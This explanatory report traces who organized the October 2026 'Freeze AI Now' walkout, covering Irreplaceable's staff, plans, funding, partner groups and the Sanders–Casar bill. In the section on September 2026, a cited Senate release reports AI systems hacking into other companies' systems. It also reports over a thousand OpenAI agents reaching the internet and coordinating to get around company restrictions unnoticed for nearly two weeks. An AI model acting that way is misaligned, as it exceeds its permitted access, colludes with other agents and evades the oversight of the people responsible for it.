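# Who organized the October 2026 "Freeze AI Now" walkout

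## The October 20 walkout and the protests that came before it

"Freeze AI Now" was a one-day protest held across the United States on Tuesday, October 20, 2026. Protesters demanded a halt to further artificial intelligence (AI) development until the public and Congress set rules for it. Students walked out on some campuses, and activists rallied in several cities. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit launched that August, called the protest. Its web page for the event, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, listed 22 partner groups by October 16.

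About two dozen people stood outside the San Francisco headquarters of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Their signs read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers." Jeremy Ornstein, an organizer with Irreplaceable, led the rally. Max Blair, an organizer with an older San Francisco protest group called Stop the AI Race, also spoke. KQED reported protests in 50 cities and college campuses nationwide. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported that dozens of students protested at SUNY Purchase, a state college north of New York City.

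Organizers in Boston expected students from MIT, Harvard and five other universities and colleges to gather at the Massachusetts State House, with the Massachusetts AI Action Network as local sponsor. Speakers were to discuss jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). This range of concerns helps to explain why people described the walkout's single demand differently.

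### What "freeze" meant

Irreplaceable wrote at the top of the walkout page that it was building a movement to "Freeze AI Now" and that the people should determine the future of AI, "not big tech CEOs." A link marked "Sign the demand" led to a petition of the same name. Local organizers and reporters gave "Freeze AI Now" a fuller meaning. The most detailed version is in *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), an invitation to an October 13 workshop at MIT where participants could help organize the walkout.

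| Wording | What would stop | What goes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Irreplaceable, walkout page | "AI" | The people decide the future of AI |
| *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* | AI development | The pause lasts until there is a plan for safety, public oversight and shared benefits |
| KQED, opening sentence | AI development | The pause gives the public and Congress time to set guardrails |
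| KQED, summary under the headline | "Rapid" AI development | Congress introduces "more thoughtful regulations" |
| Boston 25 News | AI development, nationally | The public takes a greater part in decisions about AI |

The versions differ mainly on how the freeze would end. The MIT invitation describes a pause that ends when a condition is met, and KQED's opening sentence implies the same. Their conditions differ, though, because a "plan" could exist long before any law put "guardrails" in place. The other versions present the freeze and regulation as separate demands, and it is unclear whether regulation would end the freeze.

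The other difficulty is that none of these wordings limits the freeze to frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time, which a handful of companies build. Read literally, "AI development" also covers a hospital's image-reading software, though the organizers probably did not intend that. In August, Irreplaceable's home page had described a future in which AI "speeds up science" and had asked for a "slowdown," which was narrower than a freeze. It defined this as preventing the development of AI systems that pose risks to humanity's survival. The October slogan dropped that qualification. It was also more urgent than the group's published timetable. In Irreplaceable's *Our Plan*, binding federal rules arrive by January 1, 2030, so a freeze that began in October 2026 and waited for those rules would last more than three years.

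The word "freeze" comes from the campaign against nuclear weapons in the early 1980s. Irreplaceable's walkout page recalled the million people who filled Central Park in New York on June 12, 1982, and added, "They walked out in 1982. Now it's our turn," though the 1982 event was a march and rally held on a Saturday. A few weeks earlier, the journalist Garrison Lovely had urged opponents of AI to study the same movement. According to Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, it began in 1980 with a four-page proposal by Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst and doctoral student at MIT. Forsberg wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the vehicles that deliver them. That year, activists in western Massachusetts put a freeze proposition on the ballot in three state Senate districts that Ronald Reagan carried, and 59 percent of voters approved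 it. Later propositions reached roughly a third of the American electorate and passed almost everywhere.

Forsberg believed that a simple proposal binding both sides would win "overwhelming popular support," whereas campaigns against single weapons had lost people in technical argument. "Freeze AI Now" is simple too, but less specific. Forsberg specified which activities would stop and which two governments would stop them, while the walkout's short demands leave unclear whether a company would have to stop training new models, stop releasing them, or both. The freeze that Boston 25 News described was also national, which leaves open what companies in other countries would do in the meantime.

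### Protests before the walkout

Stop the AI Race had based its own demand on that question. The group protested at Google DeepMind in September 2025, asking its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to be open to a conditional pause. According to the group, Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that he was.

The group then planned a larger protest for a Saturday in March 2026. SFist, a San Francisco news site, published the route in advance. Protesters would meet at noon at the offices of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then walk to OpenAI and on to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, with speeches at each. The organizers demanded only that every chief executive publicly commit to "pausing frontier AI development if every other lab does the same." To support this demand, they cited friendly remarks by Hassabis and by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a clause in OpenAI's charter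 about ceasing to compete with a laboratory closer to human-level AI. They also complained that in February Anthropic had "quietly dropped" its own commitment to pause.

The condition makes the promise easy to make, since no company has to stop alone. But even if every chief executive made it, they could all keep waiting for one another to pause, so someone would still have to set a date. SFist also objected that the group had not been explicit about what a pause was supposed to accomplish, and that Chinese companies would have to join, which the site thought impossible.

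In March, Stop the AI Race had asked company leaders for a voluntary promise that covered only frontier AI and depended on everyone else making it too. The organizers of the October walkout called for a halt, with no stated condition about rivals, and wanted Congress to set the rules. Stop the AI Race still joined as a partner group. Stop AI, a separate and more radical group in the Bay Area, had been staging small demonstrations there for two years with the aim of ending the AI industry altogether.

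In July, employees of the leading AI developers published an open letter asking for the ability to "pace" the frontier, meaning to slow AI development deliberately if necessary. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a statement in which Anthropic endorsed the letter and noted that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed. The request was weaker than a call to slow down immediately, and much weaker than a call for a freeze, but it made slowing AI development harder to dismiss as a concern of outsiders.

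The next protest on record in San Francisco took place on September 17, when about two dozen people gathered outside Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's annual conference, on its final day. Torrez (2026) reported on it for the television station KTVU in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. "Stop the AI Race" may be the name of the group or only a slogan. The crowd was about the same size as the one KQED found outside OpenAI five weeks later, after a month in which the politics of AI had changed a great deal.

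### The political opening of September 2026

The change began on September 3, when Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to ban "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The same day, OpenAI released Astra, a model that company president Greg Brockman said might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, or AI that equals human reasoning.

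The lawmakers presented the bill as a response to recent accidents. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases of their AI hacking into other companies' systems. It focused on an episode in July, when more than 1,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. The release said OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

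Then, within a week, people who worked on these systems began to speak in public in terms that protesters could use unedited. Irreplaceable collected seven quotations on the walkout page under the heading "In their own words," each with its date:

- Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work (the effort to make AI systems behave as intended), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent (September 8).
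- Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (September 8).
- Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wrote of AI companies "in a blind race to build a death machine first" (September 9).
- Leo Gao, an alignment researcher with five years at OpenAI, wrote that AI might kill everyone and that "we need to slow down" (September 10).
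- Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models (September 12).
- Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, named losing control of the future to AI as one of two ways that progress could go very badly (September 14).

The seventh quotation was from Sanders, taken from the announcement of September 3. The list is strong evidence of alarm because five of the seven speakers built the technology or ran the companies that did. It is weaker support for a freeze, a remedy Irreplaceable itself added to the industry's description of the problem. Amodei and Gao wanted a slower pace, Hubinger gave an estimate, and Altman described a danger. Only the Sanders quotation came from a text that proposed to halt anything by law.

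By then, demands for rules were spreading well beyond the walkout's organizers. Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* (2026), published on September 11, reported growing calls for global regulation and tied them to the insiders' warnings. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an executive order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI on September 22. But at the United Nations that week, President Donald Trump repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described the technology as a race in which the United States was ahead of China.

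Sanders and Casar unveiled their legislation on September 23. The first of its two main parts is a permanent ban on superintelligence. Their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined this as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. "Match" is a lower bar than the word "superintelligence" usually implies. If Brockman was right about Astra, a ban on those terms might have covered a model that OpenAI had already released.

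The second part would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written safety rules and a procedure for reviewing models. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and expressed hope for medical breakthroughs.

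Of the proposals in the public debate, the bill comes closest to spelling out the terms of a freeze. It limits the pause to advanced systems and names the event that would end it, while the walkout's wording was vague on both points. To address foreign competition, the bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but the domestic pause would take effect whether or not they had been reached. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to pausing without such agreements in place.

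Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report. The same report described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Even some advocates of regulation had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" but that his group preferred a more measured approach. On October 26, six days after the walkout, the campaign group Action Now opened a petition asking members of Congress to cosponsor the bill before the session ended on January 3. Resistbot's *No More Blank Checks for AI*, the petition's page, lists the bill as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in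 the House.

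## Irreplaceable, the group that called the walkout

Irreplaceable launched in August 2026, about two months before the walkout. KQED described its founders as "several climate activists, leaders of civil rights organizations and national labor unions," which, read literally, would mean that many of them already ran large organizations. The group described itself more modestly on Idealist, a job site for nonprofits, where it gave New York as its location and wrote that its team included "veterans" of the climate movement, civil rights groups, national unions and progressive election campaigns. That word could apply to a former union president or to someone who worked in a union's press office for two years.

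KQED's sentence may be a looser version of this description. The categories are nearly the same, and KQED also quoted the group's goal, to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI," which matches the plan on Irreplaceable's website. It is safer to conclude that experienced campaigners from these movements work for the group than that union and civil rights leaders founded it.

### Founders and staff

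Irreplaceable's executive director, Phil Aroneanu, co-founded the international climate campaign 350.org. He spent two decades running climate and democracy campaigns, with roles at the American Civil Liberties Union and at Climate United, a nonprofit that finances clean energy projects. This biography appeared in Hill Heat's *AI, Climate, and the Future of Work* (2026), a notice for an event Irreplaceable held in New York in September, so the group probably supplied it.

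The notice gives Aroneanu's title but does not identify him as a founder of Irreplaceable. The group's website links to a "Founder's Note," in the singular, while KQED wrote of several founders. It is unconfirmed who founded the group and whether Aroneanu was a founder.

Aroneanu's years at 350.org help explain the form of the protest. That organization became known for days of action, in which local volunteers held their own events in many places under a shared slogan. The walkout worked in much the same way. Jon Warnow, another co-founder of 350.org, became executive director of Humans in Control, one of the walkout's partner groups, on August 10, according to Humans in Control (2026). This shared history may have helped Irreplaceable, a new group, find partners quickly, but it is not evidence that Aroneanu and Warnow planned their AI campaigns together.

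The organizer Jeremy Ornstein led the San Francisco rally. His earlier career is unclear, and there is no confirmation that he ever had a role in the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group that joined the walkout as a partner.

Job ads give some idea of the rest of the staff. Around August 20, Irreplaceable was looking for an operations director or manager, a senior digital manager and an organizing director. The full ads for two of these posts, *Operations Director / Manager* and *Organizing Director*, don't name the employer, but the job titles and team description match those on Idealist. Both refer to "a small team of experienced organizers, campaigners, and communicators." The operations ad also mentions an unnamed chief of staff, as well as outside lawyers and accounting contractors. The group's general application form includes the line "We're not actively hiring," but the line was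 already there in August, when these three jobs were open, so it doesn't show whether hiring later stopped.

The organizing vacancy matters most for the walkout because Irreplaceable was still advertising for someone to build its national organizing program two months before it held a national protest. The person hired would design the group's whole method of organizing "from the ground up," including recruitment, training and mass protests. It is unclear whether anyone had started in the job by October 20.

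### A say, a stake and a slowdown

Irreplaceable listed three aims on its home page in August. The first, "a say," is for ordinary Americans, not companies, to decide how and where people use AI. The second, "a stake," is an economy that works for everyone, not only for "Big AI" and its executives. The group defined the third, the "slowdown," as blocking only systems that threaten humanity's survival or the planet.

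Only the third of these aims comes close to the walkout's demand. A town that wants to refuse a data center is asking for a say. A worker who loses a job to software might want a stake, perhaps through a tax on AI companies or a share of their profits. Neither a say nor a stake would necessarily slow the development of more capable models, and a slowdown would not by itself give that worker any money.

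On its home page, the group did not explain how the government would carry out any of the three aims. It proposed no new agency, tax or licensing system, and set no threshold for deciding which AI systems were too dangerous to build, partly because it planned to agree on a federal program with other organizations later. Until then, the aims were more useful for recruiting people than as a policy Congress could vote on.

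The home page introduced these aims with complaints about jobs, children's safety and electricity bills, followed by the claim that technology executives "openly admit they're building a doomsday machine." Irreplaceable's careers page was more direct, listing the prevention of "the development of superintelligence that poses existential risks to humans and the planet" as part of the group's purpose. Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the group opposes all superintelligence or would accept a kind shown to be safe.

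*Organizing Director* makes clear why Irreplaceable led with everyday complaints. It criticizes earlier work on AI risk as "white papers and closed-door meetings" and says that "organized grassroots political power" was missing. Candidates for the job therefore needed at least ten years in organizing and a "populist orientation," but on AI policy, a willingness to learn was enough.

This approach can appeal to more people, because far more people have an electricity bill than have an opinion about superintelligence. But someone who joins over a bill may be satisfied when the bill comes down. Humans in Control acknowledged the same problem in its own work, writing that one reason it might fail was that people could care about present harms without wanting to organize around the loss of control over AI.

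The ad's claim that "neither party has earned voters' trust" on AI suggests that Irreplaceable hoped to recruit Republicans as well as Democrats. But some of its staff came from progressive campaigns, and it collected donations through ActBlue, a platform that serves Democratic candidates and progressive causes. Conservatives who dislike the AI industry might hesitate to join because of these ties.

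The group does not object to using AI in its own work. *Operations Director / Manager* lists "AI tooling" first among the technology that the new hire would manage. This is consistent with the August aims, which would restrict the most dangerous systems and leave ordinary software alone, but it would be harder to reconcile with a literal reading of "Freeze AI."

### The plan for 2026 to 2030

The plan on Irreplaceable's website, as it stood at the end of August, began from the idea that public anger about AI already existed but was too scattered to matter. The industry was betting, the group wrote, that opposition would remain "a comment here, a complaint there." The plan had a stage for each year:

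- **2026:** Build a base of supporters by turning anger over data centers, electric bills, layoffs and the effects of AI on children into political power. The group hoped to bring in "millions of people."
- **2027:** Form a coalition that joins unions, consumer advocates, climate groups and child safety organizations with nurses, teachers, parents, religious leaders and other workers, and have it agree on a shared federal agenda.
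- **2028:** Use the election year to press every politician to endorse a say, a stake and a slowdown in return for the movement's support.
- **2029:** Push a new president and Congress to pass federal legislation in their first hundred days. Members of Congress who sided with the industry would face "hundreds of angry people at every town hall."
- **2030:** Have binding rules in force by January 1, including a "legal wall" against developing AI that endangers people or the planet.

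Each stage of the plan depends on the one before it. The coalition would listen to Irreplaceable only if the group had supporters of its own, and candidates in 2028 would need a program to endorse, which the coalition was supposed to write in 2027. Irreplaceable also gives up on winning federal legislation from the Trump administration. That is reasonable given the president's opposition to AI regulation, but it makes the plan's success depend heavily on one election.

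The last stage has the tightest schedule. The new president takes office on January 20, 2029, so the first hundred days end around April 30. If Congress passed a law by then, officials would have about eight months to turn it into binding rules. Under a law like the Sanders-Casar bill, they would first have to set up a new cabinet department.

A deeper problem is that the timetable doesn't match the danger. If companies really are building a doomsday machine, waiting more than three years for rules is a strange response. One reason to wait is that a demand with no chance in the present Congress could exhaust volunteers before the election that might improve its chances. But the most dangerous systems might arrive before 2030, and the rules would then come too late. The group's plan did not address this risk, and the walkout's demand for a freeze "now" fits it much better than the plan does.

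### How the walkout fits the plan

Irreplaceable began organizing the walkout before Sanders and Casar announced their bill and AI researchers began to voice their fears in public, both in September. The group's *Distributed Organizer*, a job ad that was online by September 2, invited applications for contracts of six to eight weeks to help students lead walkouts in the week of October 20. The bill and the researchers' warnings then gave Irreplaceable better material for the protest.

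The walkout fits the plan's first year as a way to find supporters. *Organizing Director* lists "signature organizing moments," such as mass protests and events spread across the country, among the director's duties. The director would also lead supporters "from a first click to hosting a house party to running a local team." A student who signed up online and then ran a campus walkout would have taken several of those steps in a few weeks. The date was also useful because it fell two weeks before the midterm elections. "Two weeks later, we will go vote," Irreplaceable wrote in the ad for walkout organizers.

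By October, the partner list on Irreplaceable's walkout page included a nurses' union, the consumer group Public Citizen and several climate organizations, groups of the kind it had not planned to recruit until 2027. But endorsing a one-day protest is a much smaller commitment than agreeing on federal legislation. The short slogan may have made it easier to sign up partners, because they could support "Freeze AI Now" without first settling which systems to freeze or for how long. The hard negotiations planned for 2027 would still have to happen.

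The demand also became stronger than the one in the plan, and this change began before September's events. At the end of August, the plan called for a "slowdown." By September 2, Irreplaceable was telling prospective organizers that students would walk out with a single demand, to "pause AI and bring it under public control." This demand was no longer limited to systems that pose existential risks. The group then replaced "pause" with "freeze," probably in September, since the petition's web address contains "202609." The warnings from inside the industry may have encouraged the stronger wording, but they cannot explain why the group had dropped the limit earlier.

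The slogan also no longer included "public control", although the walkout page still called for the people to determine the future of AI. That call resembles the first of the group's August aims, a say. The second aim, a stake in the economy, was not part of the demand. It appeared only as a complaint, when Irreplaceable listed "our careers" first among the things that people would refuse to sacrifice to AI profits.

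When Irreplaceable moved from calling for a slowdown to calling for a freeze, it seems more likely to have chosen a simpler demand for a student protest than to have changed its policy and decided that all AI development should stop at once. Unions do something similar when they open negotiations by asking for more than they expect to get. The walkout page still linked to "Our Plan" in its menu, and less than four weeks before the walkout, Aroneanu was due to discuss what a serious policy response would look like "on a 2029 horizon," according to Hill Heat. The other speaker was Garrison Lovely, the journalist who had recommended the nuclear freeze campaign as a model.

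Students who took the slogan literally were asking for an immediate halt, but the organization that recruited them had published a plan to win narrower restrictions several years later.

### Legal form and money

Irreplaceable consists of two legal entities, which the job ads identify as a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(4), after the sections of the US tax code that govern them. Many advocacy groups use this arrangement, including Humans in Control, which explained that its 501(c)(3) pays for public education and volunteer training, while its 501(c)(4) pays for candidate-related work that the 501(c)(3) "cannot legally fund." Only gifts to the 501(c)(3) are tax-deductible. Irreplaceable would probably need its 501(c)(4) for much of the plan's 2028 stage, when it intends to reward politicians who endorse its aims. It is unclear which entity paid for the walkout.

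The group's total budget is also unclear, but the salaries it advertised give a sense of scale.

| Post | Advertised pay | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Organizing director | $150,000 to $175,000 a year | Permanent |
| Operations director or manager | $130,000 to $170,000 a year | Permanent |
| Distributed organizer, for the walkout | $8,000 to $10,000 a month | Six to eight weeks |

The two senior posts would together cost between $280,000 and $345,000 a year, before retirement contributions and fully paid health insurance for the employees and their families. Each walkout organizer would earn between about $11,000 and $18,000 for the whole contract. Irreplaceable wanted walkouts on more than 100 campuses and planned to give each organizer a dozen "flagship" campuses, plus others that signed up on their own. At a dozen campuses each, eight or nine organizers would have covered 100 campuses and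 earned roughly $90,000 to $165,000 in total. This is only an illustration, because the number the group hired is unknown.

The ad shows that the walkout was a professional campaign from the beginning. The paid organizers would pitch the idea to students, set goals with them and help them with reluctant administrators and low sign-up numbers. Paid organizers do not make a student protest fake, since unions and climate groups employ them too and students still had to decide whether to walk out.

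Irreplaceable's early funding most likely came from large gifts by a few donors or foundations, though this is an inference from the timing. The group was advertising senior jobs by about August 20, when it launched, and both of the full ads promised applicants "real resources." Small online donations could hardly have supplied these so soon. Irreplaceable's home page called it "a people-powered movement" above a request for donations. That may be a fair description of the volunteers, but it does not show who paid the staff.

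Who the early donors are matters for the group's independence. A foundation concerned about human extinction might want the group to concentrate on superintelligence, for example, while a labor union might care more about layoffs. Neither the home page nor the job ads identify a donor or include rules on whose money the group will take. Humans in Control, by comparison, has a published policy of accepting gifts from employees of frontier AI companies but not from those companies' founders and top executives.

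The 2026 tax returns of Irreplaceable's two entities should show how much money the group raised and what it paid its highest earners. The public versions of such returns generally omit donors' names, so the group would have to disclose those itself. The returns are due in mid-May 2027 if the entities keep their accounts by calendar year, though the entities can ask for an extension.

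## The partner groups and what each of them wanted

On October 14, 2026, six days before the walkout, Irreplaceable listed 18 partner groups on its page for the event. By October 16, it had added four more: Generation Common Good, New York Communities for Change, Campus Climate Network and the Center for Organizing. Only three of the 22 groups began as campaigns about AI. Most of the others came from older causes, and several had far more members and experience than Irreplaceable, a two-month-old nonprofit.

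| Kind of group | Partners on October 16 | Oct. 14 | Oct. 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth and student | Gen-Z for Change, Blue Future, Voters of Tomorrow, Schools Drop ICE, Generation Common Good (new) | 4 | 5 |
| Community organizing | Make the Road States, Popular Democracy in Action, 18 Million Rising, New York Communities for Change (new), Center for Organizing (new) | 3 | 5 |
| Climate and environment | Sunrise Movement, Climate Defenders, Food & Water Watch, Campus Climate Network (new) | 3 | 4 |
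| AI | Evitable, Humans in Control, Stop the AI Race | 3 | 3 |
| Women's | Women's March, UltraViolet | 2 | 2 |
| Consumer | Public Citizen | 1 | 1 |
| Labor | National Nurses United | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear | Everyday People | 1 | 1 |

Some of these placements are debatable. Sunrise and Campus Climate Network organize young people, so a looser count would give seven youth groups. The placements of Generation Common Good and the Center for Organizing are based only on their names, and the name Everyday People could belong to almost any kind of group.

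The four late additions brought little variety to the list, since each joined a category that already had at least three groups. Labor remained the least represented part of the coalition. Irreplaceable's long-term plan called for nurses, teachers, parents and religious leaders, but of these only nurses had a national organization on the list.

### What the larger partners had asked for

In December 2025, the environmental group Food & Water Watch led more than 230 organizations in asking Congress for a national moratorium on new data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. They objected to the centers' effects on electricity prices, water supplies and the climate. Their moratorium would stop construction but let companies keep training new models in existing data centers. The walkout's freeze would, on paper, stop the training of new models but allow construction.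 In practice the two overlap, because each generation of frontier AI has needed more computing power than the last, so a long ban on construction would eventually slow the companies down.

National Nurses United, the country's largest union of registered nurses, was mainly concerned with how hospitals use AI. Hospitals have bought software that predicts which patients will get worse or how many nurses a ward needs, and the union objects when managers trust it over the nurse at the bedside. In April 2024, members of its California affiliate protested outside a Kaiser Permanente hospital in San Francisco. The union wants employers to prove that such tools are safe before using them on patients, and nurses to be free to overrule them. It backed the walkout even though a freeze on AI development was a much broader demand than its own and would achieve neither of these things for software that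 a hospital already owns.

Public Citizen, the consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971, had mostly worked on particular products and abuses. In 2023 it petitioned the Federal Election Commission to act against deepfakes, realistic fake recordings made with AI, in campaign advertising. In November 2025 it called on OpenAI to withdraw Sora 2, an app that generates video. In January 2026 UltraViolet, a women's advocacy group, joined other organizations in urging Apple and Google to drop the social network X and its chatbot, Grok, from their app stores, after users had Grok make sexualized images of real people. Both groups wanted companies to stop offering harmful products, and their campaigns didn't depend on any view about superintelligence.

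The Sunrise Movement, founded in 2017 to campaign for a Green New Deal, was probably the partner best suited to a student walkout because it has local chapters and long experience of getting young people to protest. Its objection to AI is partly about energy and partly about who holds power. In July 2025, members of its Bay Area chapter protested outside Sam Altman's house, mainly over his support for President Trump's tax and spending bill. Data centers' energy use and job losses were lesser themes.

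After the November 2026 midterms, Sunrise Movement celebrated co-founder Will Lawrence's election to Congress with a post calling for green jobs and "NOT billionaire data centers." It also urged supporters to oppose a bipartisan jobs bill that, in its view, would benefit oil companies and data centers. But its home page that month listed no AI campaign, only campaigns on immigration raids, housing and local climate action, and resistance to the Trump administration.

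Sunrise's interest in the walkout may have more to do with that last campaign, Project Rise Up, than with the group's views on AI. The campaign aims to train students and workers in mass noncooperation, starting small and building toward "larger and larger sustained action." A student walkout on any issue is practice for that. This is an inference from the group's stated strategy, and Sunrise may have joined simply because it opposes data centers.

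At least two of Irreplaceable's partners had promoted a national walkout nine months earlier. Women's March led the Free America Walkout of January 20, 2026, and Sunrise supported it, according to Defiance.news' *Last Minute Reminder*. Organizers asked people to leave work or school at 2 p.m. local time, or to pause work or spending if they could not leave. Three other supporters of the January event, 50501, People's Action and Color of Change, were not on Irreplaceable's partner list.

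It is much harder to establish what these organizations did for October 20. National Nurses United, Public Citizen and Food & Water Watch may have emailed their members, supplied speakers or paid for buses, or they may only have agreed to be listed on a web page. Sunrise's part is also unclear. Neither News 12 nor Boston 25 News mentioned any of the 22 partners in its report, though a local reporter covering a campus protest has little reason to ask which national groups endorsed it.

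### The groups that began with AI

David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, founded Evitable to organize the public against the race to build superintelligence. Its concerns were among the closest of the 22 partners' to the fear of extinction expressed in most of the quotations on the walkout page. Evitable wanted to end the race, which would mean stopping at least the most advanced AI development, so its demand was close to the walkout's. It is unclear whether Evitable contributed staff, money or hosts.

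Humans in Control shares the concern about losing control of AI but has tried to reach people by focusing on harms they already see. Its part in the walkout is unclear.

Stop the AI Race had the clearest role of any partner on the day, because Max Blair, one of its organizers, spoke at the rally outside OpenAI. It also had to change its position the most, since it backed a freeze without its earlier condition that every company pause together. The two demands are compatible if the group sees a law as the way to make every company stop at once.

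Neither version of the partner list included PauseAI or Stop AI, two of the best-known AI protest groups. PauseAI organizes in several countries and drew about 60 people to a London protest in June 2025, where they accused Google DeepMind of releasing a model without keeping its promises on risk assessment. In 2025 Stop AI demanded that the US government shut down OpenAI, close every other company building artificial general intelligence and permanently ban the technology. Members of both groups may still have attended on October 20, since nobody needed an organization's endorsement to join.

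### Dream Defenders and the Florida A&M walkout

The list also omitted groups that had some part in the day. The Massachusetts AI Action Network sponsored the Boston event but was not listed. Dream Defenders, a Florida group led by young Black and brown organizers, is a less certain case.

Dream Defenders began in 2012, after a neighborhood watch volunteer shot and killed Trayvon Martin, an unarmed Black 17-year-old, in Sanford, Florida. Its first action was a march of about 40 miles from Daytona Beach to Sanford. In the summer of 2013, after a jury acquitted the shooter, its members occupied part of the state Capitol in Tallahassee for 31 days to press the governor to call a special session of the legislature on the state's "stand your ground" self-defense law. The governor refused, but the group became nationally known. It has since campaigned mainly against police violence and mass imprisonment.

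On October 20, students at Florida A&M University, a historically Black university in Tallahassee, walked out over AI. *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout* (White, 2026), a report for the local television station WTXL, lists their concerns as surveillance, privacy and future job opportunities. The station tagged the story with the keywords "Dream Defenders" and "national day of action."

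The keyword is good evidence that Dream Defenders had some connection with the walkout, because a newsroom would be unlikely to think of the name otherwise. But it doesn't show whether, for example, the group organized the event or a member spoke at it or held a banner. The students' concerns are slight evidence of a larger role. White's summary listed surveillance first, which is a natural subject for an organization that works on policing, while the students in News 12's report talked about work and learning. But students could also have worried about surveillance without any influence from Dream Defenders.

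How the group came to take part is also unclear. It was not a listed partner on October 14 or 16, and on October 16 Irreplaceable listed no walkout in Florida. There were rallies in the state on the day of the walkout, and KQED mentioned them along with those in Los Angeles and New York. The Florida A&M walkout may therefore have been planned in the last four days, after an invitation from Irreplaceable or one of its partners. Equally, students may have planned it earlier and registered it late or not at all. There is no sign of a Dream Defenders event on AI elsewhere in Florida that day.

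If Dream Defenders did organize the walkout, it may have done more than some groups on the official list. This is a reason to treat the list as a record of endorsements, which can include inactive groups and omit very active ones.

### Ties among the partners

The 22 partners were not all independent of one another. The clearest overlap is between Sunrise Movement and Schools Drop ICE, which presses schools to cut ties with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. Sunrise lists Schools Drop ICE among its own campaigns, so one organization accounts for two of the 22 entries.

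Three of the community groups are connected through the Center for Popular Democracy, a national network of local organizing groups. Popular Democracy in Action is its political arm. New York Communities for Change has long been a member, as have the state organizations of Make the Road, which work with immigrant and working-class families. Make the Road States is their national body. These ties are looser than the one between Sunrise and its campaign, because the groups have their own staff, members and budgets, and each could have refused to take part. But an organizer who had persuaded one group could easily have reached the other two, which may be how New York Communities for Change joined between October 14 and 16.

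Counting Sunrise and its campaign as one group brings the total to 21, and counting the three Popular Democracy groups as one brings it to 19. That is still a respectable number, and the lower count doesn't make the involvement of the nurses' union or Public Citizen less significant.

Other ties are historical. Former employees of Public Citizen founded Food & Water Watch in 2005, and the two organizations have been separate since. Similarly, the leaders of Irreplaceable and Humans in Control were both previously at 350.org. Such connections are normal in American advocacy, where the same few thousand people move between organizations and know whom to call. They can also make a coalition narrower, because organizers call people who already agree with them on most things.

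The partners worked on varied causes, but every one whose politics are well known is on the left or works mostly with Democrats. Blue Future recruits young people to help elect Democrats, and Gen-Z for Change began in 2020 as TikTok for Biden. None of the 22 is recognizably conservative, and none has a religious name. Yet opposition to advanced AI crosses party lines. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its signers included Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

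Signing a statement is easier than helping with a protest, and conservatives might have been unwilling to walk out of class beside groups that campaign against ICE. Irreplaceable appealed to voters of both parties, but most of the people in its first coalition already opposed the Republican Party.

### Fear of extinction and anger over everyday harms

Within the coalition, some groups feared that future AI would kill everyone, and others were angry about what AI companies were already doing. People with these two concerns had quarreled before. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers known for criticizing language models replied that the letter dwelt on imaginary future dangers. They wanted people to focus on the exploitation of workers, the large-scale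 taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies.

The students' reasons on October 20 were mostly of the second kind. At SUNY Purchase, a senior studying math, computer science and social sciences told News 12 that AI might replace coding and other entry-level jobs. Another senior complained that people could no longer write basic essays without it. A freshman at Fordham University, in New York City, called AI dangerous and unregulated, which could apply to almost any harm. The MIT workshop that recruited organizers a week earlier was meant to cover "labor, democracy, and inequality," according to *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy*.

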